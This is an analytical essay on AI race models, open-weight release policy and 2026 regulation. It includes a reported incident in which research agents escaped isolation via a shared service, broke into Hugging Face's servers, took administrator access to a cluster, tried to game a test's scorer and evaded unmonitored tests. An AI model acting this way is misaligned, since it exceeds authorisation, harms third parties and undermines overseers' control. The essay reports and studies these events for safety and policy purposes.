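Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, enmity is 1, and the most capable team leads the runner-up by 0.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could win by choosing one just under 0.3, and it would, because it prefers a 30% chance of success to a rival's victory. The leader therefore has to lower its safety level until the runner-up no longer gains by undercutting it. That happens when the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, which is 0.2 here, so the leader wins with an 80% risk of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.4.

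The table gives the overall risk of disaster with μ at 2, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams make the race closer. The average gap between the best two teams is μ/(*n* + 1), so when μ is 2 it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. But more teams can lower the risk when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

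In the model, five bitter rivals who know one another's progress run a two-in-three risk of disaster, and just making them less hostile reduces that risk by about a third. This undermines the idea that five developers are few enough to be careful. The percentages are not forecasts, though, since nobody knows μ or *e* for the real companies.

The finding that knowledge makes the race more dangerous is less robust. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, point out that in the original model even the smallest lead decides who wins. In their model of a race between two teams, luck also plays a part. Public knowledge of capabilities then often makes the race safer, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less, and only close rivals cut back on safety. The risk rises when the loser's AI can also do harm, because losers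 tend to be weaker teams that took fewer precautions, and because each team has a reason to rely on the other's care.

### Two firms that can slow down

Real developers can also change speed in response to one another. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose, at every moment, how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within the level that safety research can handle. Once either firm exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

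Each firm cares only about its profit, which rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A firm can either race, advancing at full speed, or pace itself, advancing only as fast as safety research does.

In the simplest version, the rate at which disasters strike (the hazard) is the same however far the leader has gone beyond the safe level. What the firms do then depends on where the hazard falls:

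- **Below (1 − g)(α − β)**, lasting restraint is impossible. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow faster by this amount, which outweighs the danger.
- **Above (1 − g)α**, pacing is an equilibrium and a race by both firms is not. A firm would gain by slowing down even if its rival did not.
- **In between**, both are equilibria. Each firm will pace itself if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race.

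If α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. With a hazard of 0.9 and the discount rate that Fudenberg and Koh use, two equal firms each get 0.40 per unit of current profit if both pace themselves forever and 0.345 if both race forever, so both would rather pace. But if one firm has a small lead and slows down alone, while its rival keeps racing even after it catches up, the leader gets 0.340. This is slightly less than it would get by racing from the start, so it doesn't slow down.

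Secrecy makes restraint harder. If rivals can see a firm's progress only when it releases an AI model, the firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before they react. In the example, restraint survives only if a rival finds out within about 0.6 time units. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies, such as the research organisation METR, could shorten the delay. In the older model, a team that knows its rival is close cuts corners because it gets only one choice. In the newer model, the same knowledge lets a firm punish a rival for speeding up, and the prospect of punishment discourages firms from doing so.

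### The followers missing from both models

Neither model includes people who download an AI's weights. In the race described by Armstrong and colleagues, the first AI ends the competition, and only the winner's precautions matter. In the two-firm model, danger depends only on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond the safe level, so the other firm adds none. If both firms stayed within that level, the risk of disaster in the model would be zero. But if one of them, or a third company with an equivalent system, published its weights, a system that was safe on its developer's servers could become dangerous on somebody else's.

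The losers in the model by Emery and colleagues most resemble such followers, because their systems can also cause a disaster. But these losers are competitors and choose their precautions with winning in mind. A criminal who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model isn't trying to win the race. Reducing hostility between the leading companies or providing better information about their progress wouldn't change what he does.

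Another assumption in the models is that developers know how much danger they are accepting. A team picks its safety level, and a firm can see when it has gone further than safety research allows. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI did not know what its own agents were doing.

### How the attack on Hugging Face began

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the agents' behaviour to May, when the company was training several research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet, but they could install software through a shared internal service. On 12 May one of them left a note on that service asking others for a missing file. Agents came to use the service as a message board, and two weeks later one of them found a way to reach the internet through it.

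An internal team saw some of this in late May. By 4 July the agents had overloaded the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, accidentally wiping the message board. The managers who dealt with the outage did not realise what the board was for, so the company restarted its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents had set up another board.

In ExploitGym, the test they were taking, a model must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It has 898 tasks, including 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had given the agents a very large budget for reasoning, and they rarely gave up. On 10 July one found valid Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet, and over the next three days the agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. One noted that it had no authorisation, but went ahead after another agent posted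 "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to take part.

The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request. They counted 1,200 agents on the board and about 700 in the attack, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). They found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the test's answers, although OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the models were after the solutions. The agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept answers they had got by cheating. They didn't need to, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make the check they were trying to get around.

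The attack is strong evidence that a leading developer could not reliably align its own system. The agents pursued an aim their developer had not given them, and training had made this more likely. OpenAI found that attempts to probe hidden files and network settings became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model, and that the training then reinforced them.

It is weaker evidence about the products OpenAI sells. The company was measuring the models' full hacking ability, so it had reduced their refusals and left out the controls that surround ChatGPT. In a later test, restoring ChatGPT's standard instructions and software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. That reduction came from system-level safeguards, not from the model itself.

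Before July, OpenAI was already running monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its present monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A company can thus have a working safeguard and not apply it everywhere, even when it does not want to save money by taking a risk. For the same reason, the adoption rate, *a*, could be below 100% among well-meaning developers.

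### What a developer can do with the weights in its hands

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it stopped the remaining test runs. It deactivated and encrypted the main research model and restricted researchers' access to it. No developer could have done this to a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

It took OpenAI a week to find out, though. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether its own data was affected, Forlini reports. On the 19th a security alert led OpenAI to its own agents. By then they had also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. A company that holds a model can switch it off only while the company controls the machines the model runs on, and these agents had begun to take some of that control.

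OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also extended its monitoring to all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools, although no law required it to. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

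OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on American government websites during the summer. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. If so, the pause began several days before OpenAI announced it on 25 September.

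OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They succeeded by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, which the company fixed before resuming training. On 22 October METR and Redwood published a review, carried out earlier in the year, that had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

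These two pauses show that a company in a close race will sometimes stop its most valuable work, but not that it would stop for long. Together they lasted about 25 days. Each came after a system had already got out, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. A developer with a working alignment method that took six months to apply would face a much harder choice.

### Promises to slow down

More people at the leading companies began to ask for restraint in 2026. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the speed of AI development. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in an essay that the industry should slow down enough for safety research and institutions to catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis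 of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. Critics again warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already ahead.

Public support of this kind could matter if the actual hazard is in the middle range of the two-firm model, where a firm slows down if it expects its rival to. But a statement is easy to make, and a company that announced restraint could keep advancing in private until its next release. Restraint would be much more credible if rivals could verify it.

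The American government has not offered to enforce a slower pace. Condon reports that in September Donald Trump agreed with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page of voluntary commitments.

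The companies promised to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, such as hacking into systems without permission, during both training and use. An internal team and an outside auditor would each check that the monitoring worked, and a committee of each company's board would review the findings and make sure managers acted on them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The monitoring and the outside audit address failures behind the July attack, since OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests and no one outside the company was checking.

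None of these commitments limits how fast a company may advance. The auditors would examine a company's controls and report to its own board. A rival would learn nothing about how capable the company's unreleased models were, the information that makes restraint possible in the two-firm model.

After a meeting on 3 December with the six companies that signed the accord, the White House said that by the end of the year they would form the internal teams, hire the auditors and announce how they will set up their controls. They are to have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will aim to have the board committees meet by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A federal task force that Trump announced on 4 October is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, around the beginning of February. Until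 these dates pass, the accord is evidence of what the companies are willing to sign, but not of whether they will comply.

The government may put more pressure on the companies through existing law. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection, is investigating several of them for possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects it to require documents and testimony from executives. Such an investigation can lead to penalties for careless testing, but it doesn't stop companies from racing each other, even if they are careful.

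### Whether open-weight competitors weaken restraint

Closed developers could use open-weight competition as a reason not to slow down. The strength of that reason depends on who their closest rival is. In the race model with full information, the leader's precautions depend only on how far it is ahead of the runner-up. If the two leaders are both closed developers, an open-weight developer in third place doesn't affect how many precautions they take. On this reasoning, OpenAI and Anthropic currently face more pressure from each other than from Z.ai or Moonshot.

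That would change if the closed developers agreed to slow down together. The companies that publish their weights would then be the nearest rivals outside the agreement. On the estimates given earlier, their best models trail by roughly three to seven months. A pause of 11 days would use up little of that lead, but a year could use up all of it. The lead might last somewhat longer than those figures suggest, because followers who learn from the leaders' methods and copy their models' answers would also slow down once the leaders stopped producing anything new to imitate.

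Open weights could also raise or lower how much a developer gains by advancing, and nobody has measured which effect is larger. In the two-firm example, the hazard was 0.9 and α, the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, was 2. If free models limited what a closed developer could charge for each improvement, α might fall to 1.5. The cutoffs would then drop to 0.25 and 0.75, and a race by both firms would no longer be an equilibrium. But if customers paid only for what free models could not yet do, a closed developer would have to keep advancing to have anything to sell. If that raised α to 3, the cutoffs would be 1 and 1.5, and lasting restraint would be impossible.

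Politics probably makes an agreement harder to reach. Trump justified his refusal to slow down by saying that the United States leads China "by a lot" and intends to stay ahead. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and all six signatories of the accord are American. In the two-firm model, a leader can wait for its rival because the rival will stop once it has caught up. Z.ai or Moonshot could in principle promise to stop at that point, but the promise would not bind people who had already downloaded their models.

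## How to weigh access control against diffusion in policy

For each model, a company decides whether to publish the weights, and a government decides whether to allow it. Someone could reasonably favour publishing one model and oppose publishing another, because models differ in what they can do and in how many people could already do the same things.

### Six questions about one release

Before each release, a developer or a regulator could ask:

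1. Which capability is the worry? A model that spots flaws in code poses a different risk from one that breaks into networks by itself.
2. How much would the release add to what people can already do (its marginal risk)? Testers should remove the model's refusals first, since somebody else will.
3. How soon will others publish an equivalent model?
4. What can defenders do before then?
5. What do people without access lose?
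6. Who gains power from the restriction, and who can stop them from abusing it?

Withholding the weights prevents harm only until somebody else publishes an equivalent. If attackers with the model would do *D* of extra damage a month, and everyone else would gain *B* a month from it, withholding it for *L* months is worth roughly

L × (D − B)

plus any lasting protection that defenders build in the meantime. If an equivalent is already public, *L* is zero and withholding achieves nothing, however alarming the model is. The sum leaves out the sixth question, because nobody can put a monthly price on a small chance of tyranny.

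The answers will often be uncertain. Özcan and colleagues would put the burden of proof on the developer, who could publish an advanced model only with credible evidence of having dealt with the risks. Signatories of the July letter would probably put the burden on whoever wants to restrict publication. Özcan and colleagues have the better argument for frontier models, because a company can still publish after waiting a month but can't undo publication. Waiting protects hardly anyone, however, when several similar models have already been published.

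### An ordinary coding model

Suppose a company has a model that writes and reviews code about as well as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June. The security company Semgrep tested how well GLM-5.2 finds a common flaw, in which an application fails to check whether a user has permission to see a record. GLM-5.2 scored 39% and the best version of Anthropic's Claude Code scored 37%, on a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms. GLM-5.2 cost about 17 cents per flaw found, according to SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. But Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, said that Claude Mythos stood out for its ability to turn flaws into working attacks, and that no open model was close to that at the time.

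A criminal would therefore gain almost nothing from a second model like GLM-5.2, while programmers would get another cheap way to check their own code. Withholding it would mostly hurt ordinary businesses. According to a congressional report described in Uren's *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (2026), American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. In August, 60% of American demand on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. An executive at the French developer Mistral says in CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) that companies in regulated industries such as finance also want models they can adapt to their own defences. The company should therefore publish its model, since a restriction would mainly benefit companies that sell closed models.

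It should first confirm that the model is ordinary. When Z.ai trained GLM-5.2 further to make GLM-5.3, the score on ExploitBench rose from 24.4% to 54.4% in the company's own tests, a larger increase than it had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testers also need to give the model good tools. Dennison found that the software directing a model to the code most worth attacking made more difference than the choice of model.

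### A model that builds exploits unaided

If Anthropic had published the weights of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, nearly all the resulting damage would have been in addition to what open models already made possible, because none of them could yet build working attacks as Mythos did. According to SC Media, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. Z.ai announced one that came close after little more than four months.

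Defenders could do a lot in that time, at least where the people who found the flaws could also fix them. The restriction would have excluded many people who had done nothing wrong. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, told Hall that some providers give special access to researchers who study defence, but that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get. The restriction would also have given Anthropic power, since it chose which organisations could protect themselves first.

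As a hypothetical example, if publishing a model's weights would cause $400 million of extra damage and bring $150 million of benefits each month, withholding them for five months would be worth $1.25 billion. If vetted users could still get two thirds of the benefits, withholding the weights would be worth $1.75 billion. But if a rival published an equivalent model after two weeks, it would be worth only about $175 million, even with vetted access.

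On these assumptions, Anthropic should have withheld the weights and given defenders access, which is roughly what it did. It should also have published its criteria for access and agreed to review the restriction once an equivalent open model appeared.

In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers the opposite view, which he had defended a few weeks earlier. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence of new harm. He concluded that if Mythos had become public in April, there would have been more attacks but no sudden change in the danger. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, known as "Black October", followed. Lambert still largely stands by his claim, but he is nervous about it and admits that "fine" may be the wrong word for what is coming.

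His original evidence was weaker than it looks. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent months using Mythos to repair software, so a calm September is little evidence of what would have happened in April. Black October isn't strong evidence against him either. A disclosure is a report of a flaw, often made so that others can fix it, so a rise in disclosures may partly reflect better defence. Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit.

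The answer to the fourth question would be much worse for a model that could help someone engineer a dangerous virus, because defences against disease take far longer than five months to put in place. In that case, a developer should either keep the capability out of the model, for instance by filtering the training data, or not publish the model.

### What each policy changes

Governments can do more than allow or forbid a release. The table uses the quantities from the earlier formulas: the number of capable actors (*n*), the adoption rate (*a*), the breakthrough chance (*h*), controller misuse (*m*) and the capability lag.

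| Instrument | What it can improve | What it can worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Lowers *n* if a bad result stops publication, and *h* if defenders learn of the result | Raises *m* if officials use approval to reward or punish companies |
| Staged or vetted access | Lengthens the lag and lowers *h* by letting defenders prepare | Raises *m*, because somebody chooses who gets access |
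| Security for weights | Lengthens the lag and keeps *n* low by preventing theft | Raises *m* if secrecy also keeps out independent inspectors |
| Chip export controls | Lengthen the lag and limit how many copies foreign actors can run | Raise *m* by weakening foreign rivals of the leading developers |
| Liability for harm | Raises *a* among companies that courts can reach | Raises *m* if only the largest companies can afford the risk |
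| Funding for defence | Lowers *h* | Raises *h* for a while if people reveal flaws faster than they repair them |
| Public access to compute | Lowers *m* and *h* by letting watchdogs and defenders run strong models | Raises *n* if users can train or retrain dangerous systems |
| Limits on controllers | Lower *m*, and audits may also raise *a* | Raise *h* if they slow the response to an attack |

Many of the measures that keep *n* low or lengthen the lag also raise *m*, so they work best alongside limits on controllers. For example, a government that requires companies to vet their users could also require them to publish their criteria and let rejected applicants appeal. Public access to compute does the opposite, lowering *m* but raising *n* or shortening the lag. The operator could reduce this effect by lending processors to universities and newspapers while monitoring large training runs.

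Liability is hard to set for open weights. A developer that had to pay for all the harm others did with its model would probably stop releasing weights, but one that never had to pay would have less reason to be careful. Courts could instead hold developers liable only for harm they should have foreseen. But if courts judged foreseeability by a developer's own tests, the developer could limit its liability by not testing, so the rule would need to come with mandatory testing.

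### The law in late 2026

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts developers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, developers must use a free and open-source licence and publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

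The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of these models, open or closed, must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attackers. Protecting a model against attackers achieves little once its developer has published the weights. Because open models are hard to monitor after release, a voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards beforehand and to warn later users about the risks, Özcan and her co-authors report.

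The American system is voluntary. An executive order that Donald Trump signed on 2 June asks developers to give the government 30 days to examine their most capable models before other trusted partners get them. The government uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) warns that developers have few ways to challenge that decision.

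The White House explained the resulting framework to companies on 4 August but did not publish it, so the public details come from unnamed sources. Some told CNN that it covers only the most powerful closed models, "at least for now". The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that Chinese open-weight models are exempt, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reports that American open-weight models are too.

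The government probably lost little by exempting Chinese models, since their developers had no obvious reason to volunteer for testing. Officials can also test a published model, as anyone can. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 three weeks after the model's release, in time to help defenders but too late to affect the decision to release it. Exempting American open models is harder to justify on safety grounds, because their developers are within the government's reach and testing before release matters most when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

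The framework has also drawn complaints about power. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, said a voluntary process that covers only closed models "concentrates the uncertainty" on a few companies, according to The Standard's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*. In *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), Sen. Mark Warner asks the administration to explain its standards. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, defended a flexible approach and said formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours.

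Congress has mostly tried to promote American open models. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September. According to its sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans (2026), it would direct the Commerce Department to remove obstacles to the use of American open models and to publish assessments of models from "foreign adversaries", including their safeguards against misuse. His summary mentions neither a ban on Chinese models nor any test that American models must pass. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an editorial in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls this a double standard. The newspaper has an interest in saying so, but the ability to build exploits is equally dangerous in an American model.

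A broader House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would require independent audits of large frontier developers every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also block states from regulating AI development for three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Developers would have to give maintainers of open-source software access to models that find and fix flaws, Cybersecurity Dive reports, which would help the maintainers who struggled to keep up during Project Glasswing. But the audits would apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was about a fifth of that, so an American company of its size could publish a model like GLM-5.3 without an audit.

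China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI apply to open and closed models alike. Özcan and her co-authors found that the measures deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with tests for unexpected behaviour. Companies therefore seem to make most decisions about weights themselves, as when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks and Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register for their strongest hacking models and have announced no date for publishing the weights.

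### Competing proposals

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants mandatory government safety reviews for both open and closed models. These reviews would close the gap in the August framework and treat his company's products like everyone else's. They would also give officials the power to block any release, and the Fable 5 suspension showed that officials might do so with little explanation. A published standard, a deadline for decisions and a right of appeal would reduce that danger, but they would also make the reviews slower to adapt to new models, which is Cairncross's objection.

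OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 on 17 August, three days after Z.ai announced it. He warned that open models with hacking skills at or near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article suggests the alarm may be exaggerated because Kimi K3 failed to build full exploits, but GLM-5.3 later built some. Lambert also expected existing threats to accelerate, so he and Brockman disagree mainly about whether defenders can keep up. If defenders can't, there is reason both to fund defence and to delay releases, and Brockman's warning is consistent with either policy.

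The leading developers want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which Rep. Whitesides promotes, would let them share information about such threats. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that companies using the exemption be required in return to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

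The schedule is meant to attract businesses that choose Chinese models because American open releases come too irregularly to plan around. Once weights are public, many companies can host the same model, and competition pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. The Manhattan Institute also argues that American models would be safer. In a 2025 government test, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common tricks to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models.

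That comparison matters for a business whose customers might try to trick its chatbot. It matters much less when a criminal can retrain the weights, since nobody has yet made refusals that survive retraining. The exchange would lengthen the lag by making models harder to steal and copy, then shorten it again with each scheduled release. Whether it helps overall depends on the evaluators, who would need the authority to postpone a scheduled release. Cooperation between rivals could also raise *m* if it spread from security to prices or politics.

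The Manhattan Institute admits that few models would be both good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to release. The most likely candidates are models about as capable as the best Chinese open ones, because releasing them adds little risk.

### What one country can achieve alone

Access controls delay the spread of a model's capabilities only until someone, in any country, publishes an equivalent model. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, therefore doubts that restricting American developers would keep capable models from malicious people elsewhere.

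He is largely right about a ban on American open weights at their present level. Amazon's Ergo, for example, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro on most public benchmarks, so withdrawing it would barely change *n*. It would also push users towards Chinese models, as the brief loss of Fable 5 may already have done, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground*. But a rule against publishing the strongest American models could matter, because nobody else has an equivalent and the rule would preserve a lead of some months.

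In the earlier example, where preparation halves the chance of a breakthrough every two months, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 37% with immediate publication, 43% after a two-week hold, and 84% after a five-month hold. If China also agreed to wait, and the next publisher needed 18 months to catch up, the chance would be above 99%.

A single country can also try to lengthen the lag. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips and of distilling Claude Fable to build Kimi K3. If he is right, American controls failed badly, but Moonshot also relied on American technology and might have taken longer without it. Better enforcement and stricter checks on customers could therefore lengthen the lag somewhat, though they would not affect weights that are already public.

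Limits on which models people may use at home protect against flaws in the models' own output. The Manhattan Institute reports that the security company CrowdStrike found mentioning topics such as Tibet made DeepSeek-R1 up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. A government might reasonably keep such a model out of its power grid to avoid flawed code, but that wouldn't stop a criminal abroad from using the same model to attack the grid.

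Hedlin wants the United States to compete instead. The government would promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met set performance and safety standards, and pay only on delivery. He also suggests that closed developers sell open-weight developers the right to train on their models' answers. Businesses that now use Chinese models because they are cheaper could switch to safer American ones, and developers elsewhere could copy the safeguards. The policy would not persuade someone looking for the model with the fewest safeguards to switch.

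He also thinks competing would make an agreement with China easier, because both countries would be giving up something similar. If the United States had no strong open models, its proposals for limits might look like an attempt to hold back Chinese companies. That is plausible, but American developers would not need to publish models more capable than China's best open ones to give the United States something to bargain with.

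China's government could have reasons to accept limits. Criminals can use a model published in Beijing against Chinese banks and hospitals too, and Chinese maintainers, like American ones, need time to repair their software. A first agreement might cover only models that can build exploits unaided. Developers in both countries would warn each other's defenders and wait a fixed period before publishing, as Z.ai did on its own for two weeks.
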